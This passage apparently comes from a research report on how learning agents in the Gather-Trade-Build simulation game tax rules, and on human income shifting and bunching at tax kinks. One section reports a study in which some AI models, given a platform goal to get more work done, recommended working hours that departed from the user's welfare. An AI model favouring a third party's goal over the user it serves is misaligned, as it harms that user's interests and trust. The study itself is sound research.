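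A worker would lose by using this option if tax rates fall as income rises. Suppose it earns 200 coins after three years without income, under the schedule from the two-year example. It owes 80 coins if it leaves all the income in the final year. If it moves 150 coins back, 50 to each earlier year, all the income is taxed at 60 percent and it owes 120 coins.

The Tokyo Foundation cites a 2017 study by Gordon and Wen, which found that the welfare gains from averaging are generally small for real taxpayers but can be large for people with high incomes. Batchelder (2003), in *Taxing the Poor*, found that taxing each year separately places a disproportionate burden on low-income families, and proposed averaging a tax credit for low earners over two years.

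### Never letting marginal rates fall

A rule could also let the planner tax each year separately but bar it from setting a lower rate in a higher bracket. Every permitted schedule would then be convex, so uneven income could never save tax while rates stayed constant. This rule needs no records of past income and is easy to enforce. But it wouldn't stop workers from earning more in years when the planner lowers its rates, and workers whose incomes vary by luck would pay more tax than those who earn the same total evenly.

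The planner can currently choose from about 1.8 billion schedules, with 21 possible rates in each of seven brackets. The restriction would leave only the 888,030 in which the rate never falls from one bracket to the next. It would rule out the schedules the planner learned, because they combine high rates in the middle brackets with low rates in the brackets above.

An invented schedule from the discussion of the convex envelope shows the effect of this combination. It charges 10 percent up to 40 coins, 50 percent from 40 to 160 and 10 percent from 160 to 440. A builder with a steady income of 300 coins pays 78 coins in tax and keeps 90 percent of the next coin it earns. If rates can't fall as income rises, the marginal rate at 300 coins must be at least as high as the average rate, so collecting the same 78 coins requires a marginal rate of at least 26 percent. At that higher rate, the builder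 has less reason to build another house, and the gatherers who sell to it may lose business.

### Longer tax years and fixed rates

Doubling both the bracket cut-offs and the length of the tax year, to 200 steps, would reduce the number of year boundaries in an episode from nine to four. A worker could still alternate between low-income and high-income years, but it would have to hold back for twice as long and then pack twice as much work into the following year. If the tax year lasted the whole 1,000-step episode, the worker would have no other year to move income to.

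Longer tax years would slow redistribution. Tax on income earned halfway through a year now reaches the other workers 50 steps later, but would take 100 steps with the doubled year and 500 with a single year. Learning would also be harder, because a tax bill 200 steps away has a direct weight of only about 1 percent in an action's score, compared with 11 percent at 100 steps.

Longer years also increase the gain from shifting income across each remaining year boundary. Vickrey expected people to shift less income between long periods because they would find it harder to predict their incomes and tax rates, but he noted that anyone who did so would postpone the tax for a whole period. The workers can likewise postpone tax for a whole year. If this year's marginal rate is 40 percent, delaying a coin by one step into the next year would leave a worker better off at any new rate below 59 percent,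 up from 49 percent with 100-step years.

Another option is to keep the 100-step years but fix the rates for several years at a time. Within each block, workers couldn't gain by waiting for lower rates. They could still gain from uneven income if the fixed schedule has rates that fall as income rises. In the two-year example, where the rates never change, the whole 40-coin saving would remain.

Fixed rates would mainly restrict the learned planner, which could no longer respond each year to the workers' holdings and the market. If it set rates twice per episode instead of ten times, it would also have a fifth as many decisions to learn from. Fixed rates would affect the Saez formula less, because its rates probably change little within an episode.

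### Taxing stocks of materials

Workers can shift income by stockpiling because the simulation ignores the value of wood and stone when it calculates income. Accrual taxation would count changes in the value of a worker's stock as income. A gatherer would then owe tax on wood in the year it was gathered, so holding the wood until the next year would no longer postpone the income. A builder that bought materials would have less coin but a larger stock, so the purchase wouldn't lower its income.

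This removes the gain from stockpiling, but a builder can still choose when to build. The table compares the current rule with averaging and with accrual taxation that values materials at cost. It uses the earlier example of a builder that makes 20 houses over two years, earning 20 coins per house and paying 5 for materials.

| Plan | Current rule | Averaging over both years | Stocks taxed at cost |
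| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady: buy for 10 and build 10 each year | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Stock up only, then build 20 | 120 | 140 | 100 |
| Stock up and build 5, then build 15 | 100 | 140 | 130 |
| Build all 20 in the first year | 100 | 140 | 100 |

Accrual taxation removes most of the saving from stocking up on materials while building a few houses, because that plan relied on deducting their cost early. It makes no difference to a builder that does everything in the first year. It lowers the tax for a builder that only buys materials in the first year, since that builder no longer wastes deductions. Only averaging makes the tax the same under all four plans.

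Accrual taxation also requires valuing the stock at the end of every year, which Vickrey called almost impossible over short periods and especially hard for assets without a regular market. Wood and stone have a market in Gather-Trade-Build, and the simulation records average prices. But if the valuation used the latest price, a builder holding 50 units of wood might sell one cheaply before the year ended. A drop in price from 3 coins to 1 would take 98 coins off the value of the other 49 units and move that income to a later year. A gatherer might also not have enough coins to pay the tax. At 3 coins a unit, 30 units of unsold wood count as 90 coins of income, and a 60 percent rate would require 54 coins.

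Cumulative averaging makes valuation much less important. Vickrey would have accepted any reasonable value the taxpayer proposed, because a mistake would affect only the timing of the tax, as long as the assets were valued properly at the end of the averaging period.

### Taxes that depend on past income

Cumulative averaging is a history-dependent tax, so two workers with the same income this year can owe different amounts if their past incomes differ. The field of new dynamic public finance studies how a government should use people's income histories to set taxes when it can't observe their skill. According to Zheng and colleagues, this work can describe some properties of good taxes, such as how they affect saving or how they behave in the distant future, but it doesn't provide a complete tax policy for an economy like Gather-Trade-Build.

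For cumulative averaging without interest, the simulation would only need to also store each worker's total income so far and the tax it has paid. The planner could still set seven rates without seeing these records. A more general tax would require the planner, which now receives only last year's incomes, to observe each worker's income history. It would also need 49 rates if it depended on a worker's bracket this year and last year, and 343 if it also depended on the year before.

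A tax that uses past income to estimate skill could also create a new reason to shift income. A builder's skill doesn't change during an episode, so one high-income year is strong evidence of what it can earn later. If a high income in the first year led to higher taxes in the other nine, the builder could gain by earning no more than a gatherer at the start. Averaging avoids this because the total tax depends only on total income.

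*On Vickrey's Income Averaging* (Steinerberger and Tsyvinski, 2020) shows that three simple conditions determine how much weight an income average should give each past year. The weights approach a bell curve when the average covers a short past and decline exponentially when it covers a long one. Unequal weights can make the tax depend on the order of high- and low-income years, so they wouldn't necessarily remove the gain from timing in a ten-year episode.

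### Testing the rules on learning workers

Zheng and colleagues tested four regimes, none of which uses any of these remedies to prevent gaming, although the US-style schedule happens to have rising, fixed rates. They say their method could handle a wider range of tax policies. No one seems to have published a test of income averaging, accrual taxation or longer tax years on workers that learn.

A first experiment could hold the tax schedule fixed at the learned planner's average rates and train two groups of new workers, one under yearly taxation and the other under cumulative averaging. Both groups should observe their total income so far, so that any difference between them comes from the tax rule and not from extra information. Workers under averaging would also need to see the marginal rate at their average income. Ten training runs per group would match the number in the original four-worker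 experiments.

The experiment should measure success by how much each worker's income varies between years, rather than by the tax saving, which cumulative averaging makes zero by definition. If the builders' incomes became steadier under averaging, that would be evidence that the original workers were responding to the tax.

A second experiment would let the planner learn its own rates under each rule. If gaming had been lowering welfare, averaging should raise it, and the planner might lower its upper rates further. The flat-tax check tests the planner's training, and banning falling rates would extend that test to every schedule with rising rates. If welfare were higher under the ban once workers were fully trained, the unrestricted planner would have missed a better schedule.

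## Bunching at tax kinks, in people and in simulated workers

Taxpayers can also respond to a tax schedule within a single year by stopping at an income where the marginal rate is about to rise, which is called bunching. Economists have looked for it in millions of tax returns and used its size to estimate the elasticity of taxable income. Zheng and colleagues report only how many incomes in Gather-Trade-Build fell into each tax bracket, which is too coarse to show whether the simulated workers bunch.

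### Why people stop at an upward kink

Suppose the tax takes 20 percent of income up to 84.2 coins, one of the simulation's cut-offs, and 40 percent of anything above that. In the model that most of this research uses, set out by Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, people weigh the coin they keep against the effort of earning it, and each further coin takes more effort than the last. Under a single marginal rate τ, a person earns

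z = n · (1 − τ)^e

where n is the income the person would earn without any tax and e is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.25, everyone earns about 7 percent less at a rate of 40 percent than at 20 percent.

Someone who would earn 87 coins if taxed at 20 percent would earn only 81 if taxed at 40 percent. But 81 coins falls in the 20 percent bracket, where earning a little more is still worth the effort. Above 84.2 coins, the rate rises to 40 percent and earning more is no longer worth the effort, so this person stops at exactly 84.2.

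| Income if the rate were 20% throughout (coins) | Income with a 40% rate above 84.2 coins |
| --- | --- |
| 80 | 80 |
| 87 | 84.2 |
| 90.5 | 84.2 |
| 100 | 93.1 |
| 120 | 111.7 |

The person in the third row is the marginal buncher, who gives up the most income to stop at the kink. For a kink at z*, where the rate rises from τ₀ to τ₁, this person would otherwise earn

z* · ((1 − τ₀) / (1 − τ₁))^e = 84.2 · (0.8 / 0.6)^0.25 ≈ 90.5

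and so moves down by about 6.3 coins. Everyone who would have earned between 84.2 and 90.5 coins ends up at the kink. People with higher incomes also earn less, but stay above it.

How far the marginal buncher moves depends heavily on the elasticity and the size of the kink. If the rate rose only from 20 to 22 percent, the move would be about half a coin. With the original rates and an elasticity of 0.87, which Zheng and colleagues estimated for their workers using flat taxes, it would be about 24 coins.

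### From a spike to an elasticity

Tax records show the spike at the kink but not what each person would have earned without it, so economists run the calculation backwards. Suppose that without the kink, 1 percent of taxpayers would have earned between 84 and 85 coins, another 1 percent between 85 and 86, and so on. If 6.3 percent of taxpayers are at the kink, they must have come from a range 6.3 coins wide, which puts the marginal buncher at 90.5 coins. If B is the share of taxpayers at the kink and f the share per coin that would have been there without it, the elasticity is

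e = ln(1 + B / (f · z*)) / ln((1 − τ₀) / (1 − τ₁))

which gives 0.25 in this example.

The density f is hard to estimate because nobody observes it inside the range that the bunchers came from. Saez, whose formula the simulation uses, introduced this method in 2010. He averaged the densities just below and just above the kink, after adjusting the upper one because people above the kink have also reduced their incomes. In 2011, Raj Chetty and co-authors used a simpler approximation that assumes the density is constant, which gives 0.26 in the example.

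Real taxpayers can't control their incomes exactly, so the spike usually spreads into a hump. Chetty and co-authors leave out a window around the kink, fit a smooth curve to the rest of the distribution, and extend the curve across the window. The excess mass is the part of the hump above the curve. Bertanha and colleagues give an example in which this procedure gets both the excess mass and the missing density wrong, even though the curve fits perfectly.

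### Who bunches

Saez applied his method to US tax returns. The Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners, first grows with their earnings and then levels off. He found clear bunching at the kink where it levels off, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching at the income where federal income tax begins, and none at the other kinks.

The self-employed have more control than employees over both how much they work and how much income they report. Employers report wages to the tax authority, while a self-employed person can leave out some cash income and land exactly on the kink. Saez showed that a simple model of evasion could account for his results. Evasion is impossible in Gather-Trade-Build, so any bunching there would have to come from building, gathering or trading differently.

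Reported income can bunch even where the tax schedule has no kink. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) models a tax authority that can't afford to audit every firm. It audits the profits of firms that report less than some cut-off, just often enough that under-reporting doesn't pay. If the penalty is three times the evaded tax, auditing one report in three is enough. Firms that report the cut-off or more face no audit of their profits, so every firm with higher profits reports exactly the cut-off. If 30 percent of firms earn more than the cut-off, 30 percent of all reports are bunched there, although no firm has changed how much it produces.

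#### Adjustment costs and notches

Wage earners may bunch little because changing their hours is hard. Chetty and co-authors found in Danish tax records that larger kinks gave larger estimated elasticities, although in the simple model the elasticity shouldn't depend on the size of the kink. This could happen if finding a job with different hours takes effort, because then only a large tax increase makes the search worthwhile. Estimates from small kinks would therefore understate how strongly people respond to taxes once they have had time to adjust.

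In 2013, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem found a way to measure such frictions using notches in Pakistan's income tax. A notch is a threshold where the tax itself jumps, not just the marginal rate. Suppose a 20 percent tax applies to all income, and anyone who earns more than 84.2 coins also pays a fixed charge of 2 coins. Someone who earns 85 coins keeps 66, while someone who earns 84.2 keeps 67.4. A person above the threshold has to earn 86.7 coins to keep as much as someone who earns 84.2.

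Nobody who can choose their income freely should earn between 84.2 and 86.7 coins, because earning less would leave them with more after tax. With an elasticity of 0.25, the empty range extends to about 95.8 coins, since the extra income also has to make up for the extra effort. Researchers can estimate how common frictions are from the number of people who still earn just above the notch. In Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem found large spikes in the number of taxpayers below the notches, but most taxpayers who could have kept more money by earning less did not respond. They concluded that the underlying elasticity was modest.

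Gather-Trade-Build has no notches in its tax formula, and no employers fix its workers' hours. The workers face other frictions, though, because they earn much of their income one house at a time and need someone to trade with.

### Why a spike doesn't determine the elasticity

A large spike could mean that people respond strongly to the tax, or that many people would have earned about that much anyway. Sören Blomquist, Whitney Newey and co-authors made this objection in working papers from 2015 onwards and in a 2021 journal article. They showed that researchers can't identify the elasticity from a single kink without assuming something about the people who bunch.

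In the earlier example, 6.3 percent of taxpayers are at the kink. The range they came from could be narrow and crowded or wide and sparse:

| Average share of taxpayers per coin in that range | Width of the range (coins) | Implied elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 3.1 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 6.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.5% | 12.6 | 0.48 |

All three rows fit the same observed incomes, so more tax returns from the same year wouldn't help a researcher choose between them. The researcher also can't justify assuming a constant density by saying the range is short, because the length of the range depends on the unknown elasticity.

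Bertanha and colleagues respond by limiting how steeply the density can rise or fall. Suppose the density is 1 percent per coin at both ends of the range and can change by at most 0.1 percentage points from one coin to the next. The range is shortest if the density rises as fast as allowed to a peak in the middle and then falls, and longest if it dips instead, which puts the elasticity between 0.22 and 0.31. If the density can change by 0.16 points per coin, it can fall to zero in the middle and stay there for any distance, so we can't infer an upper limit on the elasticity from the data.

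Their second approach treats the underlying income of people at the kink as known only to lie within a range, and adds information about each taxpayer's characteristics to estimate where in that range they belong. Bertanha and colleagues applied both approaches to the kink in the Earned Income Tax Credit, using US returns from 1995 to 2004 for filers with one child.

| Filers | Saez's method | Range with a strict limit on steepness | Range with a looser limit | Using taxpayer characteristics |
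| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.32 | 0.30 to 0.36 | 0.28 to 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Self-employed | 0.81 | 0.69 to 1.18 | 0.61 or more | 0.75 |
| Self-employed, married | 0.77 | 0.56 or more | 0.48 or more | 0.55 |
| Self-employed, not married | 0.84 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.73 to 1.11 | 0.81 |

The last column uses only the quarter of the data closest to the kink. The methods roughly agree for unmarried self-employed people, but for married ones the estimate depends on the assumptions, and even under the strict limit the elasticity has no upper bound. These differences matter for policy because in Saez's 2001 formula, an elasticity of 0.48 gives a top tax rate of 48 percent, while 0.77 gives 37 percent.

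Another solution is to find out how incomes would be distributed without the kink. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) derives bounds on people's responses without assuming a particular formula for their preferences. It also notes that researchers often have a reference distribution, such as incomes from before the threshold moved or from a place without it.

In a simulation, researchers can generate the income distribution without a kink instead of assuming its shape. They could set the same tax rate on both sides of the cut-off, retrain the workers and compare the resulting incomes with those under the original tax. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because changing the tax also changes the rebate and the prices of wood and stone.

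### The gap at a downward kink

Few people should end up at a kink where the marginal rate drops, because someone who stops there would keep much more of each additional coin. If earning up to the kink was worth the effort at the high rate, earning more is worth the effort at the low one. People with slightly lower ability are better off stopping well short of the kink.

At one level of ability, a person is indifferent between an income below the kink and one above it. Nobody earns an income between the two, so the distribution has a gap. The invented schedule from the discussion of the convex envelope has a rate of 50 percent just below 160 coins and 10 percent just above. Its gap runs from about 147 to 171 coins with an elasticity of 0.25, and from about 120 to 199 with an elasticity of 0.87.

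The gap can reveal the elasticity without any assumption about how many people have each level of ability. If its edges are z_low and z_high, and the rate drops from τ₀ to τ₁, then

e = ln(z_high / z_low) / ln((1 − τ₁) / (1 − τ₀))

as Bertanha and colleagues show. This works only if people control their incomes precisely, since otherwise some would land in the gap by accident and blur its edges.

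The formula also assumes that each person stays on one side of the kink. Over several years, a worker can instead alternate between the two sides, which lowers its tax for the reasons given under "Why uneven income lowers the tax when rates fall". In the life-cycle model by Brumm and colleagues, the people who alternated between high and low earnings left such a gap around the payroll tax ceiling.

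A histogram that pools all workers and years can't show whether individual workers shift income between years. It would look the same whether half the workers always earned 100 coins and half always earned 220, or every worker alternated between the two amounts. Telling these cases apart requires following each worker from year to year.

Alternating between low and high incomes can also inflate this estimate, as it can inflate the elasticity used in the Saez regime. If a worker alternates between 40 and 440 coins under the invented schedule, it has no incomes between those two amounts, and the formula gives an elasticity of 4.1.

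### What the simulation's bracket counts show

Zheng and colleagues report that, in the four-worker economy, the learned planner made incomes between 204 and 510 coins at least 64 percent more common and incomes above 510 coins 92 percent less common. An upward kink at 510 coins could produce this pattern, because builders that would have earned more would stop there.

The percentages alone don't show where the additional incomes between 204 and 510 coins came from. Suppose another regime had 2,000 incomes in this range, so that a 64 percent increase adds 1,280. If it had 1,400 incomes above 510 coins, a 92 percent fall removes 1,288 of them, enough to account for the whole increase. If it had only 300, the fall removes 276, and about 1,000 of the additional incomes must have come from below 204 coins. These would fit the earlier explanation that low rates above 160 coins encouraged builders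 to keep working.

#### The top tax rate

The learned planner's tax schedule had an upward kink at 510 coins if the rate was higher above that income than just below it. Zheng and colleagues chart the rate above 510 coins but don't give a number in the text. The brackets from 160 to 510 coins had some of the planner's lowest average rates, which suggests that the rate rose at 510. But the planner also kept the top bracket's rate low during training, so the kink may have been small.

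In the simple model, the number of people above an upward kink depends only on the rate above it, because the lower rate doesn't apply to any extra coin they earn there. For the learned planner to have far fewer incomes above 510 coins than the US-style schedule, its top rate would have to be well above the US-style 37 percent. Bunching is a plausible explanation if the published data show such a rate, but the simple model can't account for the fall if the rate is lower.

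Other causes are possible because the workers differ from the people in that model. They value extra coins less as they get richer, and their incomes depend on what other workers buy and sell. A builder that shifts income between years might also earn just under 510 coins in its high-income years and much less in the others.

Some evidence also suggests that incomes respond weakly to the middle rates. Zheng and colleagues found that the distribution of pre-tax income did not change substantially when the planner raised these rates during training. The simple model predicts that higher middle rates would widen the gap around 160 coins. Either the workers responded less than the model predicts, or their incomes moved within the wide brackets without much changing the count in each bracket.

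#### The histogram that would show bunching

The bracket from 204 to 510 coins is more than 300 coins wide. A count treats incomes of 210 and 505 coins alike, although only the second is close enough to the upper cut-off to suggest bunching. A useful test needs a histogram of yearly incomes with much narrower bins, about 5 coins wide, and an edge between bins at every cut-off. The learned planner's average rates lead to these predictions:

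| Cut-off (coins) | Change in the learned planner's average rate | Expected pattern in yearly incomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.7 | falls slightly | small gap |
| 39.475 | rises sharply | spike |
| 160.725 | falls sharply | gap |
| 510.3 | probably rises | spike |

Each histogram should cover one worker. The best builder has 4,000 yearly incomes under each regime, or about 33 per bin if spread evenly from 0 to 600 coins. The gatherers' histograms matter most at the 39.475-coin cut-off, since a skilled builder will usually pass it early in the year.

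Income from houses could produce misleading spikes in the histogram. A worker's income tends to rise in steps, each equal to its profit on one house. If the steps happen to end near a cut-off, a spike appears there under any tax. The same histogram from runs under a flat tax would show which spikes come from the size of the steps.

Workers can still bunch by small amounts despite the steps, because they can also adjust their income through trade. A builder that is 6 coins above a cut-off near the end of the year can buy two units of wood at 3 coins each, which lowers its income to the cut-off and leaves it with wood for next year. This kind of bunching shifts income between years. The section "How people time their income" covers this connection for real taxpayers.

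Because the learned planner can change its rates every year, researchers could, as a further check, sort the tax years by whether the marginal rate rises, falls or stays the same as income crosses a given cut-off. If the workers respond to the kink, the spike should appear only in years when the rate rises there. A spike in all three groups would suggest that the size of the steps or some other feature of the economy causes it.

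The US-style schedule is a poor test of whether the workers respond to kinks, because even if they did, little bunching would be visible. Its largest rise in the marginal rate is from 12 to 22 percent, at 39.475 coins. Even with an elasticity of 0.87, the marginal buncher would lower its income by only 4.4 coins, less than half of what the least skilled worker earns for a house. The workers also choose their actions partly at random, which would blur such a small spike, as frictions do in real tax data.

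### When software chooses the income

Economists use bunching to work out how a tax affects people's welfare as well as their earnings. This assumes that people choose their own incomes. Someone who has already balanced the value of another coin against the effort of earning it loses almost nothing by earning slightly less, so the main loss from a small behavioural response is the tax revenue that the government no longer collects.

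Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, argue that this reasoning fails when an AI agent chooses the income, for example by recommending working hours or assigning shifts. They measure the problem by the change in a person's true welfare from earning slightly more:

ξ = (value of the extra coin after tax) − (burden of the effort to earn it)

ξ is zero for someone who chooses freely and isn't at a kink. If an agent makes a person work too much, ξ is negative, and a tax that reduces their hours helps them directly. If it makes them work too little, ξ is positive, and the same tax does additional harm.

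A person who freely chooses to stop at an upward kink would gain from earning more just below it and lose from earning more just above it. An agent might instead stop there because it treats the threshold as a limit to avoid or misjudges how tired its user is. The resulting spike could be just as large, even though some of the people in it would rather work more and others less. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a government needs to know how the moves that created the spike affected welfare, as well as how many people are in it.

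Their proof constructs two economies with the same people, preferences, tax schedule and distribution of income. They differ only in which income the agents choose for each worker. In one economy, a worker who produces 1.1 units per unit of labour works one unit to earn an income of 1.1. In the other, the agent gives that income to a worker who produces 1.85 units per unit of labour and so needs to work only about 0.6 units. The more productive worker would benefit more from earning extra, but total incomes and their response to tax are the same in both cases, so no one can tell the two economies apart from tax records alone.

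Zhang and colleagues also tested whether AI models make such choices. They gave five models a table of 27 working weeks, from 5 to 70 hours, with the income, fatigue and overall score for each. When told to act as a personal assistant and maximize the score, the models picked the highest-scoring week in all 450 runs. The researchers then added a platform's goal of getting more work done and ran each model 720 times. Claude still picked the highest-scoring week in 711 runs. GPT-mini chose longer hours in 196 runs and shorter hours in 11, while GLM chose longer hours in 20 and shorter hours in 65.

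These results show that models given the same conflicting goals can depart from a user's interests in opposite directions. The experiment doesn't show how agents behave at a kink, because each tax had a single rate. Bunching would also be harder to detect because agents could only choose hours in multiples of 2.5, much as income from building comes in whole houses.

In Gather-Trade-Build, the network that chooses a worker's actions is trained only on that worker's own utility, not on a platform's goal. But training can still produce a poor policy, so a worker that stops at a cut-off may not have found its best income. Researchers could check this by copying the simulation at that point, making the worker build one more house in some copies and one fewer in others, and comparing its utility at the end of the episode.

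## How people time their income

Real business owners can bunch by leaving profits in their firms, which moves income into another year. A simulated builder does something similar when it buys wood just before the tax year ends.

### Holding profits back

Self-employed people in Denmark can legally use retained earnings to lower their tax temporarily and land exactly on a kink, according to *Daniel le Maire og Bertel Schjerning får optaget artikel* (2013), a University of Copenhagen notice about an article by two of its economists. That article, *Tax bunching, income shifting and self-employment* (le Maire and Schjerning, 2013), extended Saez's bunching formula to separate this timing from real changes in earnings. Treating all the bunching as a change in earnings gave an elasticity of taxable income between 0.43 and 0.53. But more than half of the bunching was income moved between years,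 and without that part the elasticity was only 0.14 to 0.20.

Miller, Pope and Smith (2021), in *Intertemporal income shifting and the taxation of business owner-managers*, observed the timing more directly by matching the tax records of people who own and run small UK companies to their companies' records. These owner-managers decide how much profit to take out each year, and they pay personal tax only on what they take. Their personal incomes bunched sharply at the higher-rate threshold, where the marginal rate rises by 20 percentage points, but the total income their companies generated didn't bunch, even when the researchers averaged it over several years. When later reforms raised tax rates on incomes above £100,000, personal taxable income fell a lot in response, but total income showed no change even five years later.

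About half of this shifting evened out volatile incomes. Suppose a company's profit is £10,000 above the threshold one year and £10,000 below it the next. An owner who takes out each year's profit as it arrives pays the higher rate on £10,000. Keeping that money in the company until the second year saves £2,000 in personal tax. Owners who bunched in some years but not others left money in the company in good years and took it out in bad ones, and on average they retained nothing.

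These owners time their income to keep their taxable income steadier from year to year, because the tax rate rises at the threshold. The simulated workers face falling rates, so they pay less tax if their income varies more between years.

The other half of the shifting was long-term. Owners left profits in the company for years so that they could eventually close it and pay a capital gains rate of 10 percent. Half of the owners whose companies generated £150,000 a year left in more than £50,000 every year. Miller and colleagues found that the money went into cash and similar assets, not into new equipment or buildings. Hardly any owners retained enough to minimize their tax, probably because they needed money to live on and couldn't borrow cheaply against the company's savings. Owners closer to retirement retained more.

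### Moving pay across a tax change

Employees have less control over their income, but some can move it between years if their employer agrees. In May 2009, the Danish parliament passed a reform that cut the top marginal tax rate from 63 to 56 percent, starting in January 2010. High earners could save tax by having their employers pay their November or December wages in January. This would be illegal in the United States, but it was legal in Denmark because Denmark taxes wages when the employer pays them, which can be up to six months after the work.

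Kreiner, Leth-Petersen and Skov (2016), in *Tax Reforms and Intertemporal Shifting of Wage Income*, looked for shifting of wages between years in monthly payroll records. They compared about 219,000 private-sector employees who earned more than 35,000 kroner a month with about 110,000 people who earned slightly less and had little to gain from shifting. Based on the lower earners' wages, the high earners' wages were 3 percent lower than expected in November, 5 percent lower in December and 9 percent higher in January.

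A small minority caused these swings. Postponing a month's pay made it worth 18 percent more after tax, but only about 3 percent of the high earners did it. The share was nearly 8 percent among the best-paid 1 percent of employees. It was 5 to 6 percent in firms with fewer than 25 employees and about 1 percent in firms with 500 or more. The researchers found no shifting in the public sector.

Timing explained almost all of the measured response to the reform. Kreiner and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.1 using every month of 2009 and 2010, but it fell to 0.01 when they left out November, December and January. An economist who had only yearly incomes could have concluded that the tax cut made people earn more, when it mostly led a few of them to be paid later.

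#### Executives and stock options

The top US federal income tax rate rose from 31 to 39.6 percent in 1993. Many US executives held stock options, which let them buy their company's shares at a preset price. The profit usually counts as income in the year they exercise the options, so they can choose when to be taxed. The press reported that Disney's Michael Eisner and other chief executives had taken their option profits in 1992 to avoid the increase.

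Goolsbee (2000), in *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?*, studied the pay of several thousand executives from 1991 to 1995. In the short run, their taxable income fell by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent drop in the share they kept after tax. After a year, the corresponding fall was at most 0.4 percent and probably close to zero. Nearly all of the response came from executives exercising far more stock options in 1992 and fewer in 1993. Executives without options responded a sixth as much.

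Hall and Liebman (2000), in *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, looked for the same behaviour around the tax cuts of 1981 and 1986, when executives would have gained by delaying income, and found none. They reproduced Goolsbee's result for 1993, when a 1 percent cut in the share of next year's income that executives would keep after tax was associated with about 1.2 percent more income this year. But once they accounted for share prices and the value of the options that executives already held, the figure fell to about 0.1 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

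Their data on chief executives show why the 1992 surge is hard to interpret:

| Year | Top federal rate | Average option profits (millions of dollars) | Option profits as a share of the value of options held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 50% | 0.35 | 19% |
| 1987 | 38.5% | 0.59 | 27% |
| 1988 | 28% | 0.39 | 16% |
| 1991 | 31% | 0.55 | 20% |
| 1992 | 31% | 1.25 | 28% |
| 1993 | 39.6% | 0.74 | 17% |

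Executives cashed in about the same share of their stock options in 1992, when they had a tax reason to hurry, as in 1987, when they had a tax reason to wait. Share prices had risen strongly before both years, which Hall and Liebman consider a better explanation than taxes. The 1987 figure may be unusual, though, because the stock market crashed that October and some executives may have sold early. Waiting can also be harder than hurrying, because options expire.

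Gorry, Hubbard and Mathur (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income in The Presence of Intertemporal Income Shifting*, examined executives from 1992 to 2005 and again concluded that most of their response to tax was a matter of timing. The disagreement about 1992 is therefore mainly over how much of that year's surge was due to tax. Kreiner and colleagues cite another null result, a 2009 study by Heim that found no significant timing response to the US tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

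Income can also move between people. A Danish reform in 1987 let married people pass part of an unused tax allowance to their spouse. In *Income Taxes, Gross Hourly Wages, and the Anatomy of Behavioral Responses*, Sumiya and Bagger (2025) checked whether couples had shifted income between husband and wife, which would have distorted their estimates for working husbands. They found no sign of this and no bunching at the bracket cut-off.

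### Did earlier research ignore gaming?

By 2022, Goolsbee, le Maire and Schjerning, Kreiner and colleagues, and Miller and colleagues had all published work on legal income shifting. Zheng and colleagues were therefore wrong about economics when they wrote that year that the literature had focused mainly on tax evasion and not on tax gaming. Their first paper had even cited a 2000 study by Goolsbee, among research on how people respond to taxes.

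The statement is a fairer description of research that uses simulated taxpayers. The examples Zheng and colleagues give from that field are about whether small businesses report their income and how a government should choose whom to audit.

It is also fairer if gaming means changing when people work. Because a few of the Danish employees shifted very large amounts, Kreiner and colleagues argue that the employees moved their payday rather than their work. Owner-managers likewise earn the profit in one year and withdraw it in another. A simulated worker has no separate payday, so it can shift income only by changing when it works.

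Most of this research also concerns tax rates that change between years or rise with income. Neither gives a taxpayer a reason to alternate between high-income and low-income years when the rules stay the same. The closest human parallel to this alternation involves charitable gifts.

### Packing two years of gifts into one

US taxpayers can either subtract a fixed amount from their income, called the standard deduction, or itemize. Itemizing means subtracting the total of certain expenses, including mortgage interest, state and local taxes, and gifts to charity. For most gifts, a taxpayer saves tax only if the itemized total is higher than the standard deduction. Some people therefore make two years of gifts in one year and itemize, then give nothing the next year and take the standard deduction. Tax advisers call this "bunching", a different use of the word from stopping at an income threshold.

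Packing works for the same reason as alternating under a regressive schedule. Another dollar of gifts saves tax, at the donor's marginal rate, only once the donor's itemized deductions exceed the standard deduction. Tax is therefore a concave function of the year's gifts, so giving unevenly across years lowers total tax.

The rules for 2026 make the calculation slightly more complicated. The standard deduction is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple filing jointly, according to DAFgiving360, which runs charitable giving accounts. People who itemize can deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5 percent of their adjusted gross income, a floor that Fidelity Charitable's *Bunching charitable donations* includes in its calculations. People who take the standard deduction can also deduct some gifts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating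 to Charitable Contributions and Organizations*. A couple can deduct up to $2,000 in cash gifts in 2026.

Suppose a couple has an adjusted gross income of $200,000, gives $12,000 a year in cash and has $15,000 a year in other itemizable expenses. The floor is $1,000. The table applies the 2026 amounts to both years.

| Plan | Deductions in year 1 | Deductions in year 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
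| Give $12,000 each year | $34,200 | $34,200 | $68,400 |
| Give $24,000 in year 1 | $38,000 | $32,200 | $70,200 |

The couple that gives steadily does best by taking the standard deduction each year, plus the $2,000 deduction for people who don't itemize. Packing the gifts into one year raises their total deductions by $1,800, which saves about $400 in tax at a marginal rate of 22 percent. Without the $2,000 deduction, packing would have raised the total by $5,800.

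Packing three years of gifts into one works much better. It adds $11,800 to the couple's deductions over the three years and saves about $2,600 in tax. In any year when the couple itemizes, the first $17,200 of deductible gifts only brings its deductions up to the standard amount. This works like the fixed charge on high-income years under the schedule of 60 and 20 percent, so the couple gains by itemizing in fewer years.

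The timing of the new rules also matters. In an example from Missouri Southern State University, a couple with the same gifts and expenses concentrates its gifts in 2025, before the floor applied, and deducts $71,200 over 2025 and 2026, compared with $63,700 for a couple that gives steadily. If the gifts are in cash, the steady couple could deduct another $2,000 in 2026, reducing the advantage from $7,500 to $5,500.

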